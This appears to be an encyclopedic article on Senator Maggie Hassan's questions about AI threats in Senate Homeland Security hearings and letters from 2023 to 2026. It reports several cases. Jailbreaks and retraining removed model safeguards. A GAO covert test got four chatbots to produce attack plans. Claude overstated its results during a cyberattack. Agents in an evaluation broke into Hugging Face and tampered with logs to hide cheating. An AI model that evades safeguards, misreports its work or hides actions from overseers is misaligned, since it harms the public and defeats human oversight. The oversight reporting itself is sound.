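# Senator Maggie Hassan's Questions on AI Threats in the Senate Homeland Security Committee

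## Hassan's role on the committee and what a hearing question can do

Maggie Hassan, a Democrat and former governor of New Hampshire, has represented the state in the United States Senate since January 2017. She sits on the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security Committee), which oversees the Department of Homeland Security and the running of the federal government. Since 2023 she has used its hearings to ask officials and outside experts about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). Her questions have covered attacks planned with AI, cyberattacks, foreign influence operations, agencies' own use of AI, and fraud against government programs. She is due to become the committee's chair in January 2027.

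### Her posts since 2023

In 2023 and 2024 Democrats held the Senate, and Gary Peters of Michigan chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Hassan ranked third on the majority side, behind Peters and Thomas Carper of Delaware. The rosters in the committee's *Senate Report 119-8* also list her as chair of the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight (the Emerging Threats subcommittee), with Mitt Romney as its senior Republican. The subcommittee covered terrorism, disruptive technologies and disinformation, but also wasteful spending, fraud and the government's aging computer systems, which partly explains why her questions about AI range from weapons to benefit fraud.

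Republicans took the majority in January 2025, and Rand Paul of Kentucky became chair of the full committee. Hassan lost her subcommittee chairmanship. The subcommittee continued under another name with Josh Hawley of Missouri as chair, and she had no seat on it. She was now the second-ranking Democrat on the full committee. The attendance list in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nomination of Hon. Markwayne Mullin* (2026) places her directly after Peters, the ranking member (the minority's leader on the committee).

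Democrats won back the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate* by the law firm Jenner & Block. Peters had announced in January 2025 that he would not seek reelection, so Hassan is set to become chair. In a November 18 post, reproduced in Votewiser's *Margaret Wood Hassan NH Democratic Senator*, she described herself as the incoming chair and promised that one of the committee's first hearings would deal with AI safety.

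### From the witness list to the printed transcript

The chair picks a hearing's subject. The chair's staff then line up most of the witnesses, and the minority proposes its own. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024) records Peters opening the September 14, 2023, hearing on how agencies buy AI by describing it as the third in a series he had convened.

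Usually none of this is visible, but on March 8, 2023, at the first hearing of the series, the two parties argued publicly over a witness. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the printed transcript, records the full dispute. Peters said that his staff had begun work a month earlier, that staff of both parties had interviewed all three of the majority's witnesses, and that the Republicans had missed a deadline for naming theirs. Their request for the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video reached him at eight o'clock on the Friday evening before the Wednesday hearing. Peters insisted that witnesses appear in person. Senator Ron Johnson, standing in for Paul, replied that a chair should not vet the minority's witnesses, let alone veto them, and announced that Republicans would stay away. He read parts of Peterson's written testimony aloud.

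Senate rules let the minority call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if enough of its members ask, but the chair still sets the date, the room and the terms of appearance. On that March morning, Hassan questioned a panel that her own side had assembled. In 2025 and 2026, she questioned people Paul had invited.

The witness list limits what a senator can ask about much more than the announced subject does. At the September 14 hearing, Paul spent his round asking Michael Shellenberger, a journalist, about the FBI's dealings with Twitter. This had little to do with procurement, the hearing's subject, but nobody stopped him. Likewise, a senator can raise AI at a hearing about terrorism or at a nominee's confirmation, as long as a witness can answer.

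Witnesses then stand, raise their right hands and swear to tell the truth. A witness who knowingly gives a false answer on a material point can be charged with perjury. Senators hear much of what they know about AI in private meetings, where speakers are not under oath. Senator Richard Blumenthal drew that contrast on September 14, when he said he wanted many of the people who had given senators their views at a closed forum the day before to come back and testify in public, under oath.

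Senators question witnesses in timed rounds, commonly of five minutes, and the witness's answers count against the senator's time. The time stamps in Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 2 Transcript* (2023) show the effect. On October 31, 2023, Hassan was presiding when the second round began at a hearing on threats to the homeland. An exchange on the southern border took two minutes. She then asked about Iranian-backed groups, and FBI director Christopher Wray's answer took two minutes and thirteen seconds. She had meant to ask Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, the same question and to raise the northern border with him, but both became questions for the record.

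A question for the record is a written question that a senator sends to a witness after the hearing. The committee may print the answers with the transcript, and they can be long. In the contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Threats to the Homeland*, the record of a November 2022 hearing, Mayorkas's answers begin on page 160 and Wray's on page 209, so Mayorkas's take up 49 pages. Nominees also get written questions before the hearing, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nomination of Hon. Sean Cairncross, Robert Law, James Percival, Kevin Rhodes* (2025) includes responses to both kinds. Anyone who reads only the spoken exchange can therefore miss a fuller answer, or a subject that a senator raised only in writing.

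The Government Publishing Office's printed transcript comes out last, sometimes long after the hearing; the transcript of the September 14, 2023 hearing appeared in 2024. It is the best record available, though the March transcript misspells a witness's name in the middle of Hassan's questions. Commercial transcripts come out within a day or so but need more care. Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 1 Transcript* (2023) attributes the questions from Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada to Christine Abizaid, a witness.

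### Where a question fails

A five-minute round leaves a senator little time to press a witness. In a single round on March 8, 2023, Hassan asked three witnesses about cyberattacks, intelligence analysis, coordination between agencies, and the effect of AI on workers. Her only follow-up repeated the half of her first question that the witness had not answered.

A witness who does not want to answer a question can let the senator's time run out. On October 31, Johnson asked Mayorkas how many people the administration had let into the country. Mayorkas began to talk about the broken immigration system, and Johnson asked again and eventually supplied a figure himself. Senator Roger Marshall then asked how many people in the country had direct ties to Hamas, Hezbollah and similar groups. Mayorkas replied that anyone who threatened national security was the department's highest enforcement priority.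 When Marshall objected, Mayorkas said he had answered the question. Neither exchange concerned AI, but a witness could use the same technique on any subject.

Some witnesses do not have the requested information at the hearing. Wray did not have the number of active investigations that Johnson asked for and offered to see whether the FBI could provide it later. Others answer willingly but say nothing an agency could use. When Hassan asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li what federal purchasing policy must consider to keep AI safe, Li spoke of human values and a systematic approach. Hassan interrupted to connect this to the standards agencies apply when they buy the technology, and Li agreed but did not name a standard.

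A witness's answer, however clear, does not require anyone to act. Most witnesses on the AI panels of 2023 came from universities, research institutes, companies and advocacy groups, and had no authority over the federal agencies they were asked about. In May 2023, for instance, Hassan got Lynne Parker, the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, to agree that the office needed a new director, but Parker was by then at the University of Tennessee and had no power to appoint one. Written questions can also go unanswered. On October 31, Johnson told Wray that the FBI had basically ignored requests for the record from Peters, the chair. Wray disputed Johnson's wider criticism of the bureau but did not address that point.

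### What a member can do next, and what only a chair can do

A senator who is dissatisfied with an answer has three ordinary ways to follow up. The simplest is a letter to an agency or a company. She can set a deadline, name the documents she wants, and publish the letter to put some pressure on the recipient, but a letter from one senator can't compel the recipient to comply.

She can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. GAO has investigators, a right of access to agencies' records and months to work, while a senator at a hearing has minutes. Hassan has used this route for matters other than AI. PubK Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* covers her request for a review of how the Department of Homeland Security shares personal data with outside parties, after three incidents exposed such data. GAO does work required by law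 first, then requests from committee leaders, then those from individual members. The process is also slow, and the investigation of AI misuse that Hassan requested lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CP24's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

The third course is a bill, which a hearing question can help prepare. Hassan had worked with Peters on the 2022 law that made FedRAMP permanent. That program vets cloud services once on behalf of all federal agencies. In September 2023 she asked William Roberts, a procurement specialist, whether something similar could vet AI products, and he thought it would help. Such an answer settles little about how the scheme would work, but it gives a bill's sponsor supportive sworn testimony to quote.

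Hassan could do all of this in the minority. A chair can also decide when the committee meets and on what subject, whom it invites and on what terms, and which bills come up for a committee vote. The chair has a larger staff and can start the process of issuing a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, although under the rules the committee has used, the ranking member can force a vote by objecting. A senator who presides temporarily doesn't gain these powers. When Peters left for another hearing on September 14, 2023, Hassan presided for a while, which only let her recognize herself as the next speaker.

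The practical difference for AI is mostly in who has to appear before the committee. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (K&L Gates, 2026) predicts that Democratic control will bring more investigations and that the choice of committee leaders will affect the risk to private companies. In 2025 Hassan could write to an AI company, but she could not schedule a hearing and seek its chief executive's testimony, as she can from January. She still cannot make an agency follow a witness's advice, and any bill that leaves her committee must pass both houses and get the president's approval, unless Congress has the votes to override a veto.

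### The hearings on AI

Some terms recur in these exchanges. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. ChatGPT was the example senators usually gave in 2023. Companies train such systems to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for building a bomb. A jailbreak is a way to get around a refusal, for example by presenting the request as part of a novel. A deepfake is a realistic but false video, image or sound made with AI. At the March 2023 hearing, Senator Alex Padilla worried about a deepfake that would make a senator on the dais appear to say something they never said. An influence operation is a covert effort, often by a foreign state, to sway public opinion or an election, with or without deepfakes.

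Two offices also come up often. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian networks. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.

| Date | Hearing | Witnesses | Hassan's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Full committee: risks and opportunities of AI | Alexandra Reeve Givens, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Jason Matheny | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, intelligence analysis, agency coordination, workers |
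| May 16, 2023 | Full committee: AI in government | Richard Eppink, Taka Ariga, Lynne Parker, Daniel Ho, Jacob Siegel | Government's management and use of AI |
| September 14, 2023 | Full committee: buying AI | Rayid Ghani, Fei-Fei Li, Devaki Raj, William Roberts, Michael Shellenberger | Safety in purchasing, central vetting, old computer systems, help for agencies |
| September 19, 2023 | Emerging Threats subcommittee: advanced technology and national security | Gregory Allen, Jeff Alstott, Dewey Murdick | AI and national security, with Hassan in the chair |

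These cases are confirmed, but they are not a full count. On October 31, 2023, Hassan asked about fentanyl, terrorist propaganda, the safety of houses of worship, the borders and Iran, and her second round included no question on AI. This section leaves out the November 8, 2023 hearing on the philosophy of AI and the hearings from 2024 to 2026, but that does not mean she was silent at them.

The rows also rest on records of unequal quality. Official transcripts cover her questions of March 8 and September 14. The September 19 row rests on a printed record and the Senate Homeland Security Committee's own page, *Advanced Technology* (2023). The May row depends on two local reports, the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023) and Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan on role of AI*. Their accounts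 of her opening questions match almost word for word, so they very probably come from one release from her office and count as a single source.

That matters because her press releases highlight exchanges that flatter her. One, about the head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, is titled *Head of ICE Admits to Senator Hassan at Senate Hearing*. Another, *Senator Hassan Presses Homeland Security Secretary Noem on Protecting Constitutional Rights*, adds in its headline that she "Secures Commitment to Follow Court Orders". Admissions and commitments make better headlines than questions a witness evaded. The releases are reliable enough as evidence that an exchange took place, but the video or transcript is a better guide to how well it went.

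## Questions on AI-assisted weapons and terrorist attacks

On September 19, 2023, Hassan chaired a hearing of her Emerging Threats subcommittee on the dangers new technology poses to national security. Only she, Romney and James Lankford of Oklahoma asked questions, so she had several turns. All three witnesses had moved from government to research institutes. Gregory Allen, formerly of the Defense Department's AI center, was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Jeff Alstott, who had served on the National Security Council staff, was at the RAND Corporation. Dewey Murdick, once deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

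### The proposal for fundamentally safe AI

Hassan opened by saying that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks but less to the catastrophic ones, such as AI that helps terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons. She was working on a framework to support research into AI that criminals could not easily abuse and that could not easily behave in unexpected, harmful ways. She said Congress should look at how to require such designs and should eventually require all AI hardware to be "restricted to running only fundamentally safe systems". *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery by Chair Maggie Hassan* (2023) contains the same passage.

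This idea would require an agreed test of which AI systems are safe, and chips that could detect a system that had failed the test and block it from running. Hassan did not describe either. Later, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's transcript, she asked Murdick whether research into fundamentally safe AI would benefit from sustained federal investment. He said yes, and added that the field was young and had not settled its terminology. He did not call the hardware controls impossible, but he knew of no clear direction for building them and thought they needed basic research first. He suggested licensing the people who use certain models, much as states license drivers, as something the government already knew how to do.

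Few researchers would turn down research money, so Murdick's yes is weak evidence for the plan. Nobody discussed how much money it would need or which agency should spend it. Hassan got further near the end, when she asked Alstott which research questions needed answers. He named mechanistic interpretability, which he compared to neuroscience without the surgery. It studies how a model represents concepts and makes decisions, which researchers need to understand before they can make strong claims about what the model will do. He added that the technique has to keep up as models grow more powerful, or it will fail in the long run. Interpretability might one day provide the test that Hassan's plan needs, though the plan would still need the chip.

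### Biological weapons and the $800 case

Hassan's first question of the afternoon was about a story from the closed Senate forum on AI the week before. A researcher had told senators that, with $800 and a few hours of work, his team got Meta's AI system to give instructions for developing a biological weapon. She called this a jailbreak. She asked Alstott whether bad actors could use AI to develop modified biological or chemical weapons, and how to reduce the danger.

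Alstott said that there was a risk and that it would grow, though researchers were still working out its size. RAND was running an experiment to compare how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but he could not comment on unfinished results. He said biology worried him most because information had been the last barrier. Someone who learns how to build a nuclear bomb must still obtain the fissile material, whereas a pandemic pathogen multiplies in human cells. Hassan had to repeat the second half of her question before he turned to remedies. He proposed that the government test models and approve or reject each one before release. He did not address chemical weapons.

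Alstott sounded more certain in his prepared testimony than he did under questioning. In the testimony, he told the subcommittee that existing AI was "already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. His later answers are compatible with this, since a system can assist someone without making much difference, but quoting only the prepared testimony makes his view seem more alarming than it did under questioning.

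Murdick disagreed with the emphasis, saying in his opening statement that the information barrier to dangerous pathogens was already extremely low. He thought other measures probably deserved higher priority, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and managing genomic data better. Alstott also wanted DNA screening, so the two differed mainly over what stops an attacker. A chatbot that supplies knowledge is a serious danger if would-be attackers mostly lack it, but matters less if they mostly fail in the laboratory.

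Allen's testimony partly supported each view. He said the American bioweapons program employed about 4,000 people during the Second World War, while the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps in the 1990s with a handful of trained scientists. Yet Aum's attempts failed even though its members had scientific training. Allen also pointed out that existing screening rules rely on lists of known pathogens, and AI might help someone design one that is not listed. Unfortunately, Hassan did not ask the witnesses to debate their disagreement, which was the most important one of the hearing.

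RAND published its results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Some teams planned attacks using a language model and the internet, and others used the internet alone. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans. This supports Murdick's view for the models of 2023, but the experiment involved few teams and tested planning, not laboratory work.

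Models have improved greatly since then, and the evidence has become harder to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models under stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. Neither had proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon, but Anthropic said it could no longer rule this out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. Among 153 novices, 5.2 percent of those with language models completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Stronger models have since replaced those used in the trial, so its result is not a reliable guide to what a novice could do with the models of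 late 2026.

The $800 case probably involved retraining a model rather than jailbreaking it. According to press accounts of the forum, the speaker was Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, and the system was Llama 2. Meta had published that model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in July 2023. Anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Harris reportedly said his team had removed the safety controls, and $800 is a more plausible price for a training run than for a cleverly worded request. In October 2023 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported doing the same to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly answered Harris that such instructions were already on the internet, which was also Murdick's view.

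A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can monitor conversations, fix a weakness and suspend an account, but it can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded and retrained. Alstott had said in his opening statement that once a developer publishes a model in its entirety, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped". The remaining options are testing before release, which he proposed, or some control over the machines that run the copy. Hassan's hardware proposal therefore suits the case she described better than the word "jailbreak" does, though it was also the proposal with no known way to carry it out.

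### Fentanyl, drones and chips

Hassan, whose state was hit hard by the opioid epidemic, next asked Alstott whether criminals could use AI to develop new fentanyl analogs, chemical variants of the drug that can evade tests and existing laws. Alstott said he had only adjacent knowledge of the subject, but he thought anyone developing analogs would want machine learning tools, whether chatbots or models specialized for chemistry. Hassan said they would have to work out a response and moved on. The exchange established that the idea is plausible, but not whether traffickers were doing it. The panel did not include a chemist or drug enforcement official, who might have known.

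Hassan asked Allen whether the federal government was investing enough to prepare for drone attacks in the United States. He praised the work of the Defense and Homeland Security departments but described a gap in their defenses. Many of their countermeasures attack the communications link between a drone and its remote operator. In Ukraine, where such jamming had become routine, both sides were turning to autonomous drones, which have no link to attack. Many of the defenses that Homeland Security had been buying would not stop those drones. Allen did not say how much closing the gap would cost, but his answer was the most specific Hassan got all afternoon, and it concerned a department that her committee oversees.

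She also asked Allen how much allied cooperation matters in keeping advanced technology from adversaries. She noted that U.S. restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China would have achieved far less if the Netherlands and Japan had not added their own. Allen agreed, and added that one Chinese memory-chip company reportedly had 800 people working for more than two years on ways to do without American technology, while the entire American export control agency had 300 employees and faced a budget cut after inflation. Congress could fix the agency's shortage of resources, although export controls fall mainly under the Senate Banking Committee rather than Hassan's.

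Hassan also asked all three witnesses which other technologies were especially prone to misuse by terrorists and similar groups, and whether the government had the resources and expertise to counter them. Allen named deepfakes and Murdick named cybersecurity. Alstott returned to biological weapons, where he said he would direct most of his attention. He mentioned fairly recent near misses "within the classified record", a claim the public cannot check.

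Romney asked who should be responsible. He said he was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it and doubted that senators could draft the technical rules themselves. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, with a few exceptions. He said no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed", and listed an independent agency, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and the Energy Department as options for that job. Allen thought a new body was worth considering but warned that the government had too few people who understood AI. Murdick wanted to begin by collecting reports of actual harm and strengthening the AI auditing workforce, and named GAO as one place where auditors might work.

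### The GAO investigation

GAO later audited AI systems for Hassan, though not necessarily because of Murdick's remark. She asked the agency to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on November 18, was unusual for an agency that normally reviews government programs. In spring 2026, investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

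In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them every time. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports an interview in which Kevin Walsh of GAO described the findings of one company, which he did not name. The company had looked at more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third drew harmless answers, a third drew refusals and a third were redirected to something less harmful. Walsh granted that this almost showed off the safeguards, but the investigators had still obtained what they were after.

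GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, who confirmed that the attacks could work. The plans also contained mistakes. The Associated Press reports that one had roads in the wrong place, and that for another, investigators found high walls that would have made the targets difficult to see. These errors offer limited comfort, because an attacker who visited the site could notice them as easily as the investigators did. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), GAO called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided. GAO did not predict that an attack would succeed, which would also depend on things like the weather and the police.

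GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information was not new. The chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. This partly supports Murdick, who had said that the information was easy to find, but his argument left out the time and effort needed to put it together. How much time the chatbots saved is less certain because all four tests used one, and GAO, unlike RAND, had no team working without AI for comparison. None of the tests involved biological weapons, so the investigation does not help answer Hassan's first question of 2023.

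GAO also tested each chatbot only once and withheld which chatbot produced which plan. The results show that all four could fail, but not how often or which was safest. On the day of the release, Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. That fairly describes what happened to GAO's investigators, but GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

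All four companies sent replies, which GAO printed:

| Company | Chatbot | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Took the finding seriously and accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content; could not verify GAO's results and disputed the comparison between models |
| Google | Gemini | Said that GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remains |
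| SpaceXAI | Grok | Said that it works to improve safety with each release |

According to Brinsa, OpenAI did its own review of 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. GAO still got a usable plan from ChatGPT. Both results can be true because a few bad answers may be enough, and answers that look acceptable individually can be dangerous together. A company will miss both risks if it measures safety by the share of answers that comply with its policy.

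According to FedScoop, all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. That is plausible, since AI companies replace their models every few months, but only repeating the tests could confirm it. The companies can act because they run these chatbots themselves, but the one account suspension that Brinsa describes came after testing had ended, when the investigators already had their plan.

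### The planned hearing and two bills

Hassan has promised a hearing on AI safety for early 2027. It could fill a gap left by the 2023 hearing, whose panel included nobody from an AI company. Witnesses from the four companies that GAO tested could testify under oath about what they have changed since the spring.

She has also backed two bills on the subject. In December 2024, she joined Romney and three other senators in introducing the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act to address extreme risks from AI, including biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release, and it would have required sellers of advanced chips to verify their customers' identities. Alstott had recommended assessments before release and customer checks at large computing centers, and had named Commerce as a department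 that could do the work. Many other experts were making similar proposals by then, so the similarity does not show that the bill came from his testimony. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

*Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, a release from Hassan's office, describes the second, smaller bill, the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025, which she introduced with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Department of Homeland Security would run two research competitions with prizes, one for interpretability, the field that Alstott named in 2023, and one for adversarial robustness, meaning a system's resistance to deliberate manipulation, including jailbreaks. The bill would provide $2 million a year for five years. Alstott had told the subcommittee that a single training run already cost millions of dollars and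 would soon cost billions.

Neither competition is for hardware controls, although Murdick had said that these needed basic research before anyone could build them. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, Hassan will have to introduce it again.

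## Questions on AI-enabled cyberattacks and foreign influence operations

When Hassan asked in September 2023 about misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, Murdick named cybersecurity. Such groups usually have small budgets, he said, and want money, recruits, publicity or disruption. Attackers also had more computer systems to target than before, partly because AI itself runs on computers. He therefore expected many of the threats from these groups to arise in cybersecurity, especially when the aim was disruption.

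Hassan took this to mean that the government should put talent and money into cybersecurity early. Murdick added that the work did not require the most highly trained researchers. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's transcript, he wanted people with applied skills, including many whom others would call non-technical. This was practical advice for a committee that oversees federal hiring, but it barely covered how AI would change an attack. Murdick had mentioned in his opening statement that AI could make foreign states' phishing more effective, but nobody on the panel described an AI system that carries out most of a break-in itself. Two years later, Hassan wrote to the White House about such a system.

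### The letter about Claude Code

On December 2, 2025, Hassan and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who also sits on the Homeland Security Committee, sent a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The month before, the AI company Anthropic had reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with little supervision. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

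Hassan and Ernst (2025) repeated Anthropic's main figures. In September 2025 the group targeted 30 organizations in several countries, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human involvement, at speeds the company called "physically impossible" for human hackers. Several of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude found the target's internal services, mapped its network and identified the most valuable systems, such as databases.

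The hackers got this help by telling Claude that it was doing defensive work for legitimate companies, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the House subcommittees that nobody had broken into the company or tampered with the model's code. The hackers had jailbroken the model, and any customer with a convincing enough cover story could have done the same.

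The 80 to 90 percent figure is a share of the tasks, and Anthropic's report said that people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. The company also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have passwords that did not work, a finding that Hassan and Ernst left out. CyberScoop reported that some experts thought the tools still fell short in important ways, even as some lawmakers and executives declared that the era of AI hacking had arrived. Nearly everything the public knew about the attack came from Anthropic, so there was good reason to ask the government what it knew independently.

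The senators asked Cairncross six sets of questions and requested answers by January 9, 2026:

1. When did Anthropic notify his office, or an agency it coordinates with, about the attack?
2. Which agencies were involved in the investigation and response, and how were they helping Anthropic and the victims?
3. Was there evidence that the group had targeted U.S. agencies or contractors, and had any of those attacks succeeded?
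4. Did his office know of other cases in which an autonomous AI agent had conducted a cyberattack in a similar way?
5. How would his office work with AI companies and other businesses to limit such attacks and the damage from them?
6. How could Congress best support his office against the threat?

The questions about notification and American targets are the best of these, because they have factual answers that only the government or Anthropic could give. About two months passed between the attack and Anthropic's public report. If the company told the government early, agencies could have used that time to warn other likely victims. If it did not, Congress had a reason to consider the mandatory incident reports Murdick had recommended in 2023. The last two questions are much easier to answer with generalities.

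It is unclear whether Cairncross replied. His office did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Cybersecurity Dive, and neither senator appears to have published an answer. He may have answered privately, which would be normal if the details were classified. Members of the House also wrote to him, on May 13, 2026, about AI systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than companies can handle the reports. Hassan and Ernst had mostly wanted information, but the House letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) asked him to bring government and industry together to plan for this.

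### Questions to Cairncross, Plankey and Mullin

Hassan had questioned Cairncross in person on June 5, 2025, when he was the nominee for National Cyber Director, but none of her spoken questions to him were about AI. She asked all five nominees that day whether they would follow the law or an unlawful order from the president. Cairncross said he did not believe the president would ever give such an order, but that he would be faithful to the law. She then spent most of her round on another nominee's understanding of habeas corpus, the right to make the government justify a detention in court.

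Hassan later asked Cairncross to help renew the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which was due to expire in September. He said he looked forward to working with her on it. She pointed out that most state and local governments lacked the money or the experts to defend themselves. Peters had already obtained a firmer commitment from him on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was also about to expire. That law shields companies from liability when they share information about threats with the government and each other. Hassan said she wanted to work on it too.

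Other Democrats raised AI and budget cuts. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan said AI was making attacks more capable and asked how Cairncross could justify a $495 million cut to cybersecurity. Andy Kim of New Jersey asked why CISA should shrink while threats grew. The committee's record shows that Cairncross agreed about the threat but did not defend the cut directly. He talked about imposing consequences on foreign attackers and about the private sector's large share of the country's defenses.

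When Sean Plankey, the nominee to lead CISA, appeared on July 24, 2025, Hassan asked whether he supported more money for the same grants and what would happen if Congress failed to provide it. He said he "absolutely" supported them, especially for rural areas, but did not say what would happen if they ran out. Hassan gave part of the answer herself, saying that New Hampshire has 234 cities and towns, many of them very small, and that one weak network can endanger the others. CISA still had an acting director in May 2026.

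Hassan's AI question at that hearing was for Pedro Allende, the nominee to run the Department of Homeland Security's science and technology directorate. She asked how he would decide which AI risks to tackle first. A 2024 department plan called for the directorate to develop ways to evaluate whether terrorists and criminals could misuse powerful models. OpenAI had just released a model that it classified as highly capable of helping to produce biological harm.

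Allende said he was a lawyer and manager and would consult the directorate's experts. He added that the type of model mattered, and offered to discuss the details with her staff. Hassan asked whether he felt any urgency and what his plan was. He said he did, but he didn't rank his priorities, and she finally asked, "How are you qualified for the job?" The exchange, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations of Pedro Allende, Sean Plankey, Christopher Fox, and Edward O'Connell* (2026), is some of her better questioning on AI. A nominee can't be expected to know a directorate's classified work, but he should be able to say whether pandemics are a higher priority than phishing.

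By the time Markwayne Mullin appeared in March 2026 as the nominee for Secretary of Homeland Security, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce. Hassan asked him about that loss and the hundreds of millions of dollars his predecessor, Kristi Noem, had cut from the agency's budget. The Record's *DHS nominee Mullin pressed on restoring CISA staffing* reports that he would not say whether he would restore the money or rehire people. He promised to recruit "the best and brightest" and to staff the agency adequately, but said he did not know "what the mission requires".

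The question was about defensive capacity, and The Record's account of it does not mention AI. Mullin's answer left him free to call almost any number of staff adequate. Hassan could have asked by what date he would know what the mission required, or how many vacancies there were in the teams that help cities and utilities.

She returned to the staffing losses in a May 19, 2026, letter to CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen. A contractor had reportedly left lists of the agency's accounts and passwords publicly accessible online. Hassan (2026) requested a classified briefing by June 5 and asked twelve questions, including whether anyone had used the passwords to get in. She noted that CISA had lost almost all its senior leaders in 2025. The letter does not mention AI either, but an automated attacker can quickly find and try exposed passwords.

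### The attacks of 2026 and the rogue AI hearing

By fall 2026, the rise in AI-assisted attacks had made the condition of these defenses more urgent. On September 30, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems, told a Senate subcommittee that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on such systems, though not necessarily inventing new ones. He described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords in quick succession. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

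Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reports Gaudette's warning that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. His testimony makes Hassan's questions about grants and staffing seem more relevant to AI than when she asked them. A town can change a default password without an AI specialist, but someone must be assigned to check for it. One case can't show how often such basic measures will be enough, particularly against an attacker with a better model.

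The hearing was mainly about attacks that no human had ordered. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July on about 10,000 AI agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, for example by interfering with logs.

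In their letter, Hassan and Ernst used the word "autonomous" for something more familiar than the Hugging Face case. People had directed Claude in 2025, and the government could respond to them as it does to other foreign hackers. The Hugging Face case is closer to the unexpected behavior that Hassan wanted fundamentally safe AI to rule out.

The available record does not show Hassan taking part in the hearing. Liu quotes or cites only Senators Hawley (who chaired it), Kim, Peters, Ernst and Ruben Gallego of Arizona. The official hearing page, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), names witnesses and does not record her as a participant. She did not sit on the subcommittee, so her absence would not be unusual.

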